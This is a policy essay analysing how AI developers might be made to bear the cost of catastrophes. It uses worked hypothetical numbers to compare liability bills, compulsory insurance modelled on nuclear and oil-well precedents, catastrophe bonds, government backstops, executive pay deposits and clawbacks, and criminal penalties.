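The bill would make liability fall as the harm grew. If an AI agent caused $900 million of damage through negligence, its developer could owe the full amount, but if it caused $2 billion of damage that counted as a critical harm, the developer could owe nothing. The hypothetical developer could publish a plan that left out the $30 billion of precautions, and it would owe nothing after a catastrophe unless a court found the omission reckless. The bill would also stop most of the lawsuits in which Weil wants courts to award punitive damages, because many near misses would be large enough to count as critical harms.

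The two leading specialist developers disagreed about the bill. OpenAI supported it as a step towards consistent rules across the states, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*. Anthropic opposed it, saying that a transparency law should not be a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Scott Wisor of the Secure AI project, which campaigns for AI safety laws, said his group's polling in Illinois found that 90% of respondents opposed exempting AI companies from liability. Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026), which relays his remarks to Wired, describes a poll question about exemption in general, so voters might have been more supportive of a bill that exempted companies only under certain conditions.

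The Illinois Senate sent *SB3444* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026) back to its Assignments Committee on May 22 without a floor vote. In July, Governor JB Pritzker signed a different law, which requires independent safety audits of AI models. Both companies had endorsed it, according to Zimmermann's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (2026). *SB3502*, another Illinois bill from the same session, would instead have let people sue AI developers under product liability rules.

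Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or the RISE Act, in June 2025. It covers AI tools used by doctors, lawyers and other professionals, so it is aimed more at cases such as a misdiagnosis than at an engineered epidemic. Developers would gain immunity from lawsuits if they published details about their models, and the professionals would remain responsible for checking the results. Lummis said the bill "doesn't create blanket immunity for AI", according to PYMNTS. AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025) lists no co-sponsors and no action since its introduction. The bill will lapse if it is not enacted before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

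Federal law could also affect liability by overriding state law. In September, senators were negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). In the House, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own requirements on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the act would preserve generally applicable law, so ordinary negligence claims should survive. Representative Lori Trahan, one of the act's two sponsors, now wants it to leave stricter state laws in place.

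In October, Trahan also proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for outsiders to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Several senators from both parties want to go further and add criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

Trahan's party, the Democrats, will control both chambers of Congress from January, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). New immunity for developers now looks unlikely to pass, but neither majority is large enough to override a presidential veto of a stricter liability law.

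## Insurance, government backstops and catastrophe bonds

Liability takes money from a developer after a disaster, when it may have little left. With insurance, another company commits its capital beforehand. The insurer collects a premium and pays the victims if the disaster happens. Because it expects to lose more on riskier customers, it has a reason to charge them more, so a dangerous decision could raise a developer's premium long before anyone sued.

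### What a fair premium would do

A fair premium equals the average loss the insurer expects to pay. The catastrophe in the running example costs $20,000 billion, so the fair premium for full cover is $200 billion if the developer builds without care and $100 billion if it takes care. After paying the premium, the developer expects to lose $50 billion without care and gain $20 billion with it, just as a company with unlimited assets would. The $30 billion precaution saves $100 billion in premium, so the developer buys it.

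This works only if the insurer can tell whether the developer has been careful. Suppose it can't, and it charges $100 billion on the assumption of care. The developer is fully covered, so it gains $50 billion without care and only $20 billion with it. It skips care, and the insurer loses $100 billion on average. An insurer that expected this would charge $200 billion whatever the developer promised, and the developer would abandon the project. Society would lose the $50 billion that careful building would have brought, $20 billion to the developer and $30 billion to everyone else.

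Insurance can also make a developer less careful. An uninsured developer with $1,000 billion of its own to lose would pay up to $5 billion to halve the risk. If it insured that $1,000 billion at a premium that didn't depend on its conduct, it would refuse even a $1 billion precaution. The cover therefore has to come on top of the developer's own assets. The $30 billion precaution pays for itself only when $6,000 billion is at stake, so insurers would have to put up $5,000 billion. Reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, had a little over $700 billion of capital worldwide in 2025, and they needed it for hurricanes, earthquakes and all their other risks.

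### What developers can buy

OpenAI had bought cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, according to a Financial Times report summarized by Insurance Journal (2025), though one of the newspaper's sources thought the true figure was much lower. At fair prices, taking precautions would cut the premium on $300 million of cover from $3 million to $1.5 million, a saving far too small to justify spending $30 billion on them.

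A year later, little had changed. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in Hindustan Times, reports that the reinsurer Munich Re sells insurance against errors by AI models, with limits of up to $50 million. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said the biggest developers would happily buy billions of dollars of cover and could afford it, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

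Insurers have good reasons to hold back from covering AI. They usually set prices from past losses, and there are few from AI. They also rely on accidents happening separately, as house fires in different towns do, but one fault in a popular model could hurt thousands of customers on the same day. Anthropic told investors that its insurance might not be enough. The National Law Review quotes the company's warning that no single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

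Insurers are beginning to exclude AI from ordinary policies. Verisk, which supplies standard policy forms to much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI this year. Insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states by the middle of 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Filing an exclusion only allows an insurer to use it, and few have used one yet. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk that insurers carry is "silent", meaning the policy neither includes nor excludes it. Marsh, the largest broker, wrote to leading insurers in October that exclusions would be a backward step and cause disputes.

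Some developers may insure themselves instead. OpenAI has considered setting up a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures. A captive can put money aside for claims, but that money comes from the developer, so it adds nothing to what victims could collect.

Even a small policy may be useful, because underwriters often test an AI system before they agree to cover it. The policy then shows regulators and investors that an outsider has examined the system and is willing to risk money on it.

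### Compulsory cover in the Texas oil fields

The best evidence on compulsory cover comes from small oil companies. Old, unplugged wells can leak into groundwater, and if a company goes bankrupt, the state is left to plug its wells. In 2001, Texas extended an earlier rule to all producers, requiring each to provide a deposit or buy a surety bond, in which an insurer promises to pay the state up to a set amount if the producer goes bankrupt without cleaning up.

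*Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (Boomhower, 2015) compares Texas producers that already had bonds with similar ones that didn't yet, in the same month and at the same oil price. This was possible because Texas phased in its bond requirement. Producers had to comply when they next renewed their annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The renewal month depended on when they had first applied, often many years earlier, so who needed a bond first was a matter of chance.

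About 6% of producers left the industry at once, on top of the usual departures. Those that left were mostly small and more likely to have poor environmental records. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*, which accompanies the version published in 2019, reports that 28% of the smallest fifth of producers left in the year of the change, compared with 17% the year before, while the figure for the largest fifth stayed at 7%. The smallest four-fifths cut their output by about 5% when they became bonded, while the largest producers carried on as before.

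Environmental outcomes also improved. Departing companies left 65% fewer unplugged wells per site they had operated, and violations of water protection rules fell by about a quarter. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled eruptions from a well, fell by 69%, or by 51% when Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison. These estimates are less certain than the one for departures because they mostly compare Texas before and after the change. But he found that the state's other new drilling rules from those years were largely procedural.

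The bonds were small compared with cleanup costs. A producer with ten wells could comply with a $25,000 bond, while Boomhower estimates that plugging a well and cleaning the site costs about $14,300 on average. *A Cleaner Path for Oil in Texas* (2020), a report by the campaign group Environment Texas, calculates that bonds from bankrupt companies covered less than 16% of what the state spent on plugging in 2015. Texas still had nearly 8,900 inactive wells without an owner in 2025, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). Companies can also avoid cleanup costs by selling their wells. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, find that American oil companies often sell their least profitable wells to companies with less revenue, and that wells are less likely to be plugged after they are sold.

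Compulsory bonds changed the oil industry even though they covered only part of the damage, apparently because insurers were reluctant to back the worst producers cheaply. Insurers could judge those producers by thousands of wells and years of violations, but they have no comparable record for AI catastrophes. The largest oil companies could already pay for their accidents, so they didn't change. An AI company worth $1 trillion that caused a $20 trillion loss would be unable to cover the damage, as the smallest drillers were, and no insurer is big enough to guarantee payment.

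### When insurance makes companies more careful

Economists have long argued over whether insurers reduce accidents or merely pay for them. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout says the answer depends on how careful a company would be without insurance. If it would already take the right amount of care, insurance can only make it less careful. If it would take too little care because it couldn't pay the damages, is racing a rival or has overconfident founders, an insurer's inspections may increase its care more than the coverage reduces it.

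An insurer can encourage customers to be safer by making them pay the first part of any loss, charging less for safer conduct, sending inspectors, requiring certain precautions, and refusing to pay after gross negligence. Insurers can also fund research that benefits all their customers. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, notes that American car insurers funded crash ratings and lobbied for compulsory airbags. His conclusion that insurers can improve safety suits his employer, unlike his doubts about the judgment-proof problem.

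Insurers don't always put safety first. After some cyberattacks, the insurer's lawyers have stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. That reduces what the insurer has to pay but leaves the company as vulnerable as before. The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff think liability insurers are unlikely to price AI risks in a way that makes developers safer. Trout replies that even a crude premium based on a company's size would discourage reckless expansion, though he accepts that it wouldn't reward precautions.

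Trout thinks a general requirement to carry insurance would be a mistake. Customers already punish developers for ordinary product failures, so insurers could add most by covering catastrophes, which ordinary policies tend to leave out. He would require the few largest developers to carry that cover and would not let them insure themselves through captives. He would prefer them to form a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by its customers. Members would pay for each other's disasters, so each would want the others inspected. If the developers refused to form one, the government could force insurers to offer cover through a joint pool.

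Unless other insurers joined, a mutual insurer could pay out no more than its members own, as with Friedman's shared liability. That would be far less than the losses in the hypothetical catastrophe.

### The nuclear precedent

Trout's model for this is nuclear power. In the 1950s, insurers offered about $60 million of coverage for an American nuclear plant, while a 1957 government study estimated that the worst accident could cause $7 billion in property damage. Electricity companies were unwilling to build on those terms. Congress responded that year with the Price-Anderson Act, which it has since renewed several times, most recently until 2065.

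| Part of the loss | Who paid under the 1957 law | Who pays now |
|---|---|---|
| The first part | Private insurers, up to $60 million | Private insurers, up to $500 million |
| The next part | The government, up to $500 million | The owners of every American reactor, up to about $16 billion in total |
| Anything more | Nobody was liable | Nobody is liable, but Congress has promised to act |

If a reactor has an accident today, a pool of private insurers pays the first $500 million. Above that, the owners of the country's roughly 95 reactors must each contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in instalments of no more than about $25 million a year. Congress replaced the government's share with these contributions in 1975, when there were enough reactors to raise the money. After a serious accident, the owner gives up most of its legal defences, so victims don't have to prove carelessness.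 The owner's policy also covers its suppliers, which gives victims a single fund to claim from.

The law caps everyone's combined liability at the total of these payments. If the damage is greater, Congress has promised to take whatever action it finds necessary to compensate the public fully. It has set no money aside for this, and it could bill the industry, taxpayers or both. The Supreme Court upheld the cap in 1978.

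Claims from an American nuclear accident have never reached the cap. Insurers paid about $71 million after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan has passed 10 trillion yen, roughly four times the American fund.

The liability cap is a subsidy, since reactor owners don't pay to insure the damage above it. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated in 1990 that it was worth about $22 million a year for each reactor. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected the calculation in 1998 and got a little over $2 million. The estimates differed about tenfold even though the technology had decades of records.

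Trout is more impressed by the insurers. In the 1970s, with very little data, they estimated that a serious incident would happen about once every 400 reactor-years, compared with once every 20,000 in a government report of the time. The Three Mile Island meltdown happened after American plants had run for a total of a few hundred reactor-years. One accident can't establish a rate, but the insurers, who had money at stake, were evidently closer. Reactor owners also began inspecting one another's plants after 1979, and insurers use the resulting ratings when they set premiums.

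### Limited liability with compulsory insurance

Trout made two proposals in 2024 that adapt this system to AI. One follows the private half of Price-Anderson. The developer would be liable for a catastrophe its model caused, however careful it had been. It alone would be liable, so victims wouldn't have to sue its customers or the company whose computers it rented. The law would cap the developer's liability and require it to carry insurance up to the cap. Trout puts all the liability on developers because they can prevent a disaster more cheaply than anyone else.

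The limit is meant to make the risk insurable, but it could weaken a rich developer's incentive to take care. With a limit of $16 billion, the hypothetical developer would expect to pay $160 million in damages if it were careless and $80 million if it took care, a saving of $80 million. Without a limit, care would save it $5 billion. A low limit would help victims of smaller accidents collect damages and bring in an insurer with reason to inspect the developer. But it would also spare the owners much of the loss that now gives them some reason to be careful.

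### An indemnity priced by experts

Trout's other proposal, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), makes the government the insurer. Anyone training a model with more than a certain amount of computing power would have to pay a fee for each training run, and in return the government would cover the damages from a disaster. He offers this as an alternative to Weil's punitive damages. A developer would know the fee before training but could only guess what a jury might award.

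The fee for a government backstop has to reflect the risk. Under Price-Anderson, the government used to charge reactor owners $30 a year for each megawatt of heat their plant could produce. A 3,000-megawatt plant paid $90,000 a year for $500 million of cover, regardless of how good its staff were. As Trout points out, owners could cut the fee only by building a smaller plant.

He would set the fee by surveying experts, most of them independent and some of them working for developers. A government agency would estimate how much damage each kind of disaster would do, and the experts would estimate how likely it was. To encourage honesty, he would pay them using the Bayesian Truth Serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts how the others will answer. Experts earn a bonus for answers that are more common than the group predicted.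 For example, if 30% of the experts choose "1%" when the group expected only 20% to, those who chose it earn a bonus.

The method rewards honesty because people take their own opinion as a hint about what others think. Someone who believes the risk is 1% will expect that answer to be more common than the rest of the group predicts, and so will expect to do best by giving it. The method fails if experts collude or if most of them lie, and even honest estimates can be inaccurate. Developers have an incentive to give low figures, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee.

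In the running example, the right fee is the part of the expected loss that the company could not pay itself, which is $190 billion without care and $95 billion with it. The company would choose care as long as doing so cuts the fee by more than $25 billion, so it would still choose care if the experts underestimated the risk almost fourfold. There is less room to overestimate the risk. If the experts' estimate is more than about a fifth too high, even the careful project loses money and the company drops it.

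Those results depend on charging careful developers a lower fee. Trout recommends basing the fee on computing power, adjusted for how efficiently the developer uses it. He also mentions individual fees, which he would need because two developers who train equally large models could differ greatly in their precautions. A fee based on size alone would charge them the same, repeating the nuclear mistake.

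Trout would spend the money on safety research through a matching scheme called quadratic financing, which favours projects with many backers. The scheme sets a project's funding by adding the square roots of the contributions and squaring the total. A project that receives $1 million from each of four developers would get $16 million, including $12 million from the government, while one that receives $4 million from a single developer would get no match. The matching is meant to overcome each developer's preference for letting the others pay for safety research that helps them all.

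A government fee is the only one of these schemes that could charge for the risk of extinction. A private insurer would charge nothing for that risk, since nobody would be left to make a claim. The government couldn't pay either, as Trout admits, but it could collect the fee in advance. The fee for a 1% risk of extinction would be $800 trillion, so in practice it would be a ban.

### Catastrophe bonds

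Investors might take on risks that insurers refuse. Insurers already sell catastrophe bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate company, which keeps it in safe assets. The investors receive a high rate of interest each year, called the coupon. If the disaster described in the contract happens, the money pays for the damage and the investors lose it. Otherwise they get it back when the bond ends.

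AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that frontier developers issue catastrophe bonds. Each developer's coupon would depend on an independent safety score, so a careless developer would pay more. Buyers would want to see safety test results before investing, which would give developers a reason to publish them and accept outside audits.

The contract has to state what triggers the payment. A court's award of damages would be accurate but could take years. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of a certain quantity of resources without permission, would release the money quickly, but choosing an event that reliably means disaster is hard. The contract could also pay when AI losses across the industry pass a set total. Nobody would then have to prove whose model was responsible, but careful developers would help pay for losses caused by careless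 ones. The article suggests locking the money away as soon as a measurable failure occurs and paying it out once a court confirms who is liable.

The World Bank's pandemic bonds, of which it sold $320 million in 2017, show how a payout trigger can go wrong. An Ebola outbreak that began in Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people, but the bonds paid nothing because the disease had not spread widely enough to other countries. They paid about $196 million for Covid-19, but only in the spring of 2020, when the virus had spread around the world.

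Hedge funds and specialist funds are the most likely buyers of AI catastrophe bonds. They like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes rarely move the stock market. An AI disaster probably would, but an investor could offset this risk by also betting against technology shares.

The article estimates that investors who expected to lose 2% of their money a year on such bonds would want a coupon of 10% to 14%, five to seven times the expected loss. Five developers paying $10 million a year each could support $350 million to $500 million of bonds. Even $500 million would cover only one forty-thousandth of the hypothetical catastrophe, and the article's hoped-for total within several years is at most $3 billion to $5 billion. If full cover could be bought at the same multiple, it would cost the careful developer $500 billion to $700 billion, and the developer would give up its project.

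Catastrophe bonds might be more useful as a forecast of the danger. If nobody bought them at a plausible price, that would suggest the danger was greater than developers admitted. The price still wouldn't reflect the risk of human extinction, because holding the bond would leave an investor no worse off if everyone died.

### Free and underpriced backstops

If private money can't cover the loss, governments could promise to. The table gives the invented company's expected gain under different promises.

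| Arrangement | Without care | With care |
|---|---|---|
| No government cover | +$140bn | +$115bn |
| Free cover for losses above the company's assets | +$140bn | +$115bn |
| Free cover for everything, including the company's own losses | +$150bn | +$120bn |
| Cover above the company's assets for a flat $100bn | +$40bn | +$15bn |
| Cover above the company's assets, priced by risk | −$50bn | +$20bn |

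Free government cover for losses above the company's assets would compensate victims at taxpayers' expense without making the developer more careful. Free cover for all losses would be worse, because the company would lose its reason to buy even cheap precautions. Charging a flat fee would raise money but give the company no financial reason to take more care. An underpriced guarantee could also make it easier for a company to borrow, because lenders would worry less about a disaster, but those lenders might then be less likely to insist on precautions.

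The American government already provides such cover for terrorism without charging insurers in advance. After the attacks of September 11, 2001 cost insurers about $32.5 billion, they limited terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Since 2002, the government has agreed to pay most of the insured losses from a very large attack, though it can recover some of the money afterwards through a surcharge on policies. Free cover suits terrorism better than AI because the owner of an insured office block, unlike an AI developer, does not make the disaster more likely.

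AI companies have been wary of publicly asking for government help. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal backstop for loans could make it easier to finance computer chips, but she withdrew the remark within hours. Sam Altman then wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. He had previously told the economist Tyler Cowen that he expected the government to end up as the insurer of last resort. He explained that he had meant disasters so large that only a government could handle them, such as an AI-assisted cyberattack on essential services, and that he did not want the government to write insurance policies for AI companies. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout.

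By October 2026, some industry officials were calling for a federal backstop for liability, according to Hindustan Times, which does not name them. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its investors might bear uninsured losses.

Altman's prediction is compatible with his objection to formal policies, but together they describe a free backstop. Trout argues that a government cannot credibly refuse to help the victims of a huge disaster or to rescue an industry the economy depends on. If so, developers already have some protection and pay nothing for it. Charging them would not raise enough to cover the worst case. Even the $190 billion fee is less than 1% of the hypothetical loss, which equals about two-thirds of a year's American output. The main purpose of charging would be to make the company choose care.

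## Putting executives' and employees' own money and liberty at risk

Companies pay the insurance premiums and damages, but their executives and employees decide whether to spend another six months on testing. Some reformers therefore want to change what these people personally stand to lose.

Paying executives in shares gives them the same bias as the company. Suppose an executive owns 1% of the invented developer, a stake worth $10 billion. The executive's share of the $30 billion spent on care is $300 million. That spending lowers the chance of losing the stake by half a percentage point, which is worth $50 million to the executive. Skipping care therefore leaves the executive $250 million better off.

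Making executives hold their shares for longer wouldn't change this sum. Writing about banks after the 2008 crash, the Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk (2009) argued that executives who can sell early have a reason to inflate this year's profits at the expense of later ones, which longer holding periods help prevent. But he also argued that even executives whose pay perfectly matched the interests of long-term shareholders would be insulated from losses that fell on depositors, bondholders and the government.

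### A deposit that executives can lose

Suppose a regulator makes the executive deposit money with an independent body and forfeit it if the model causes a near miss. As before, the chance of a near miss is 20% without care and 10% with it. Care then saves the executive 10% of the deposit on average, which is more than the $0.25 billion if the deposit exceeds $2.5 billion.

That is a quarter of the value of the executive's shares, and the fraction is the same for a holding of any size. An engineer with $4 million of stock and some say over testing would need more than $1 million on deposit. The table shows how the deposit the executive needs depends on what triggers the loss.

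| The executive loses the deposit after | Chance without care | Chance with care | Deposit must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any near miss | 20% | 10% | $2.5bn |
| A near miss, if an inquiry finds that the company skipped care | 20% | 0% | $1.25bn |
| Any near miss that becomes public, if half stay hidden | 10% | 5% | $5bn |
| The catastrophe itself | 1% | 0.5% | $50bn |

If the executive lost the deposit only after a catastrophe, it would have to be five times their whole stake. Having them lose it after near misses too makes the sum manageable, because near misses are more common and so care reduces their probability by more. But if a carelessly developed model had only a 4% chance of a near miss and care halved that chance, the deposit would have to exceed $12.5 billion.

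A deposit can also be too large. The careful project brings the executive $1.15 billion, so with a 10% chance of forfeiture, a deposit above $11.5 billion would lead the executive to cancel the project even though it benefits society. Any deposit between $2.5 billion and $11.5 billion leads to the right choice, which gives the regulator room for error. These sums are far below the $950 billion in near-miss damages that the company would owe under Weil's proposal, because the deposit only has to outweigh one person's share of the cost of care.

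Shareholders would try to undo the arrangement by promising to repay the executive's lost deposit. Skipping care gains them $25 billion, while the promise would cost them $0.5 billion on average, given a 20% chance of having to pay $2.5 billion. A deposit rule would have to forbid such repayments and any insurance with the same effect.

### Sharing the lenders' losses

Bebchuk and Spamann (2010), in *Regulating Bankers' Pay*, described bankers' shares as a highly levered bet, one made mostly with borrowed money. Bankers share in the shareholders' gains, while other people absorb much of the loss. In the *Taipei Times* (2010), Bebchuk suggested paying executives a percentage of the combined value of the bank's common shares, preferred shares and bonds, rather than of the common shares alone.

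Having executives hold the developer's debt as well as its shares would have stopped the failing developer from rushing out its untested model, a gamble that gained its owners $80 billion on average and cost its suppliers $100 billion. An executive with 1% of the shares gains $0.8 billion on average from the gamble, but one who also holds 1% of the debt loses $0.2 billion on average and so refuses it. The debt would have to include the computing contracts, since they are the developer's largest obligations.

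In *Executive Compensation and Risk Taking*, Patrick Bolton, Hamid Mehran and Joel Shapiro propose tying part of a bank chief's pay to the price of credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if the bank fails to repay its debts. The price rises when traders think default has become more likely, so the chief's pay would fall before anyone had lost money. If precautions cut this year's chance of bankruptcy by half a percentage point, and lenders would lose 60% in a bankruptcy, the fair price of protecting $100 of debt would fall by 30 cents. Traders would have to know about the precautions for the price to reflect them, though, and AI developers keep much of their safety work private.

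Neither idea does much at a financially healthy developer, because the outsiders who would suffer most from a catastrophe don't own its bonds. If the hypothetical company also owed $100 billion, taking care would reduce its lenders' expected losses by at most $0.5 billion. An executive with 1% of both the shares and the debt would still lose about $245 million by choosing care.

### Deferring pay and taking it back

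Bank regulators have relied more on the timing of pay. According to the Bank of England's *Bonus regulation aligning reward with risk in the banking sector*, British rules made banks pay at least half of each award in shares or similar instruments and, from 2016, defer some awards for up to seven years. If a problem emerged, a bank had up to ten years to cancel pay that had not yet vested (malus) or demand back pay that had (clawback). Regulators have since shortened the longest deferral periods.

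Deferring bonuses works partly because losses in bad years can cancel gains in good ones. Suppose a trader's strategy makes or loses $100 million each year with equal probability, and the trader gets 10% of any profit. If the bank pays the bonus yearly, the trader can expect $10 million over two years, though the strategy makes nothing on average. If the bonus depends on the two-year total, the trader can expect only $5 million. In a model by Jokivuolle and colleagues, summarized by the World Economic Forum (2015), bonuses similarly act as a series of options on future profits, and they encourage more risk when the bank defers them less.

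Other theorists doubt that more deferral is always better. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, in *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*, find that a moderate delay reliably makes a manager more careful only if the manager could earn enough elsewhere. Strict delays backfire because managers dislike waiting for their pay, which makes it more expensive for the bank to motivate care, so it settles for less. Leading AI researchers can easily find other well-paid work, so this theory supports moderate deferral for them.

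Warwick Business School's *Study finds clawback could make banks too risk averse* reports its researchers' mathematical finding that deferring share-based bonuses cannot by itself correct excessive risk-taking. The researchers also worry that if a bank claws back pay after any large loss, even from people who managed the risk properly, those people may become too cautious. The oversized deposit makes the invented executive too cautious in the same way.

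Sakalauskaite and Harris (2022), reviewing a decade of bankers' pay rules, call the field evidence limited. Some rules were associated with less risk when they were introduced. The European Union's cap on bonuses, which Britain dropped in October 2023, seems to have shifted top executives' pay from bonuses to salaries, and some researchers found that the affected banks performed worse. *How Removing Limits on Bankers' Incentive Pay Affects Bank Risk and Value* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) says nobody has shown that pay restrictions are either necessary or sufficient to limit bank risk.

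In a 2015 paper, Lilian Chan and three colleagues compared American companies that had voluntarily adopted clawbacks for misstated accounts with companies that hadn't. After adoption, managers manipulated their accounting estimates less, but they cut spending on things like research to reach the same profit targets, so total manipulation did not fall. An AI executive who would lose money over one kind of near miss might similarly shift the risk to an area the rule didn't cover.

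Since December 2023, companies listed in the United States have had to recover some of their executives' incentive pay when their accounts turn out to be wrong, even if the executives were not at fault. The companies may not reimburse the executives for what they lose. The rule doesn't cover shares that vest simply with time. It also doesn't apply to safety failures, so a chief executive whose company's model had broken into other companies' systems would lose no pay under it as long as the accounts were right.

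### Bankers whose wedding date set their liability

The best evidence that personal exposure to losses makes managers careful comes from nineteenth-century New England. Traditionally, much of a woman's property passed to her husband when she married, so his creditors could take it. States then passed laws that protected a wife's property from her husband's debts, but only for new marriages. A banker with $20,000 whose wife brought $30,000 to the marriage might lose $50,000 if they married before the law, but only $20,000 if they married after it.

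*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) used these laws to compare banks between 1867 and 1880. Banks whose managers had married after a law took effect borrowed more relative to their own funds, were slower to admit losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The differences were largest where the law had protected the most wealth.

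Lawmakers did not design the marriage laws with banks in mind, which makes the comparison unusually clean. Bankers who married later were probably younger, and youth might explain some of the recklessness, but it would not easily explain why the effect grew with the amount of protected wealth. It is less clear how far the result applies to AI executives, who face a small chance of a disaster that has never happened, whereas a New England banker knew his borrowers and could expect a bad loan to ruin him within a few years.

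### Named duties

In a large company, it can be hard to identify who made a bad decision. Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016, makes firms state in writing what each senior manager is responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can fine or ban that manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it.

A case at the bank TSB shows how this might apply to software. In April 2018, TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them couldn't use their accounts properly for weeks. In 2023, regulators fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not done enough to check that a supplier was ready. Regulators could similarly require a frontier developer to name the person responsible for testing a model before release. But a fine of that size would not deter someone with $10 billion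 of stock, so the threat of a ban from the industry would have to be the main deterrent.

British regulators also asked financial firms whether they needed a named manager specifically for AI. The responses opposed the idea, according to Corporate Compliance Insights' *AI Governance Is Becoming Named Accountability*, and managers now answer for AI under their existing duties. These duties apply to the banks and insurers that use AI, not to the companies that train it.

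Directors can also face derivative claims, in which shareholders sue them on the company's behalf. The National Law Review warns that boards might face such claims if they failed to demand proper AI governance. Past cases suggest the directors would rarely pay with their own money. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max killed 346 people, a lawsuit against the directors ended in 2021 with a $237.5 million settlement, which their insurers paid.

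### Prison

Insurance cannot transfer a prison sentence to someone else, and a year in prison takes as much time from a billionaire as from an engineer. Prosecutors usually have to prove intent or recklessness, but some laws require less. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president, who had been fined $250 over a rat-infested warehouse. He had delegated the cleaning but had the authority to make sure it was done.

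Criminal law can also punish people for skipping a precaution, without waiting for a disaster or a near miss. After an explosion killed 29 West Virginia coal miners in 2010, Don Blankenship, the mining company's chief executive, was convicted of conspiring to break mine safety rules and served a year in prison. Prosecutors did not have to show that he had caused the explosion. The penalty can be smaller when it applies to the breach rather than the disaster. If inspectors caught half of all companies that skipped a compulsory precaution, the hypothetical executive would comply to avoid any penalty worse than losing $0.5 billion.

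In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban the most powerful AI systems and halt some other advanced development until a new federal department could approve it. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) reports that company decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei Could Face 20 Years In Jail* (2026) compares the penalties to those for illegal work on nuclear weapons. The bill was still in committee in early November. Other senators want criminal liability for makers of advanced models without a ban, but Congress has enacted neither proposal.

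In April, British MPs backed criminal liability for senior technology executives whose companies fail to remove intimate images shared without consent, according to *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal* (Figueiredo, 2026). But they rejected proposals to make it a crime to develop a harmful chatbot. Two months later, the law firm RPC wrote in *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026) that it saw no immediate risk for AI developers.

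Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 also allows companies to be held criminally liable for offences that senior managers commit within their actual or apparent authority, the New Law Journal explains. Shareholders then pay for the manager's crime, which may encourage them to supervise the manager but doesn't increase the manager's personal risk.

### What unvested shares do to staff

Engineers and researchers often see a danger before executives do, so it matters whether they feel free to object. Employees lose their unvested shares if they leave. An employee with $4 million of unvested stock who thinks objecting to a release carries a 10% chance of dismissal expects to lose $400,000 by speaking up. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of persuading the invented developer to take care would save ten lives on average, but the employee alone would bear the expected loss.

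In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI required departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company or risk losing their vested equity. The terms also barred them from mentioning the promise. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left over safety concerns, refused to sign, although he said the equity was about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the provision. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and it released former staff from the promise.

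Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told her. He still had a financial interest in the industry because he owned equity in OpenAI, but a critic who has given up money is easier to believe than one who left with a fortune. Coxon also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he worried about what pressure would do later.

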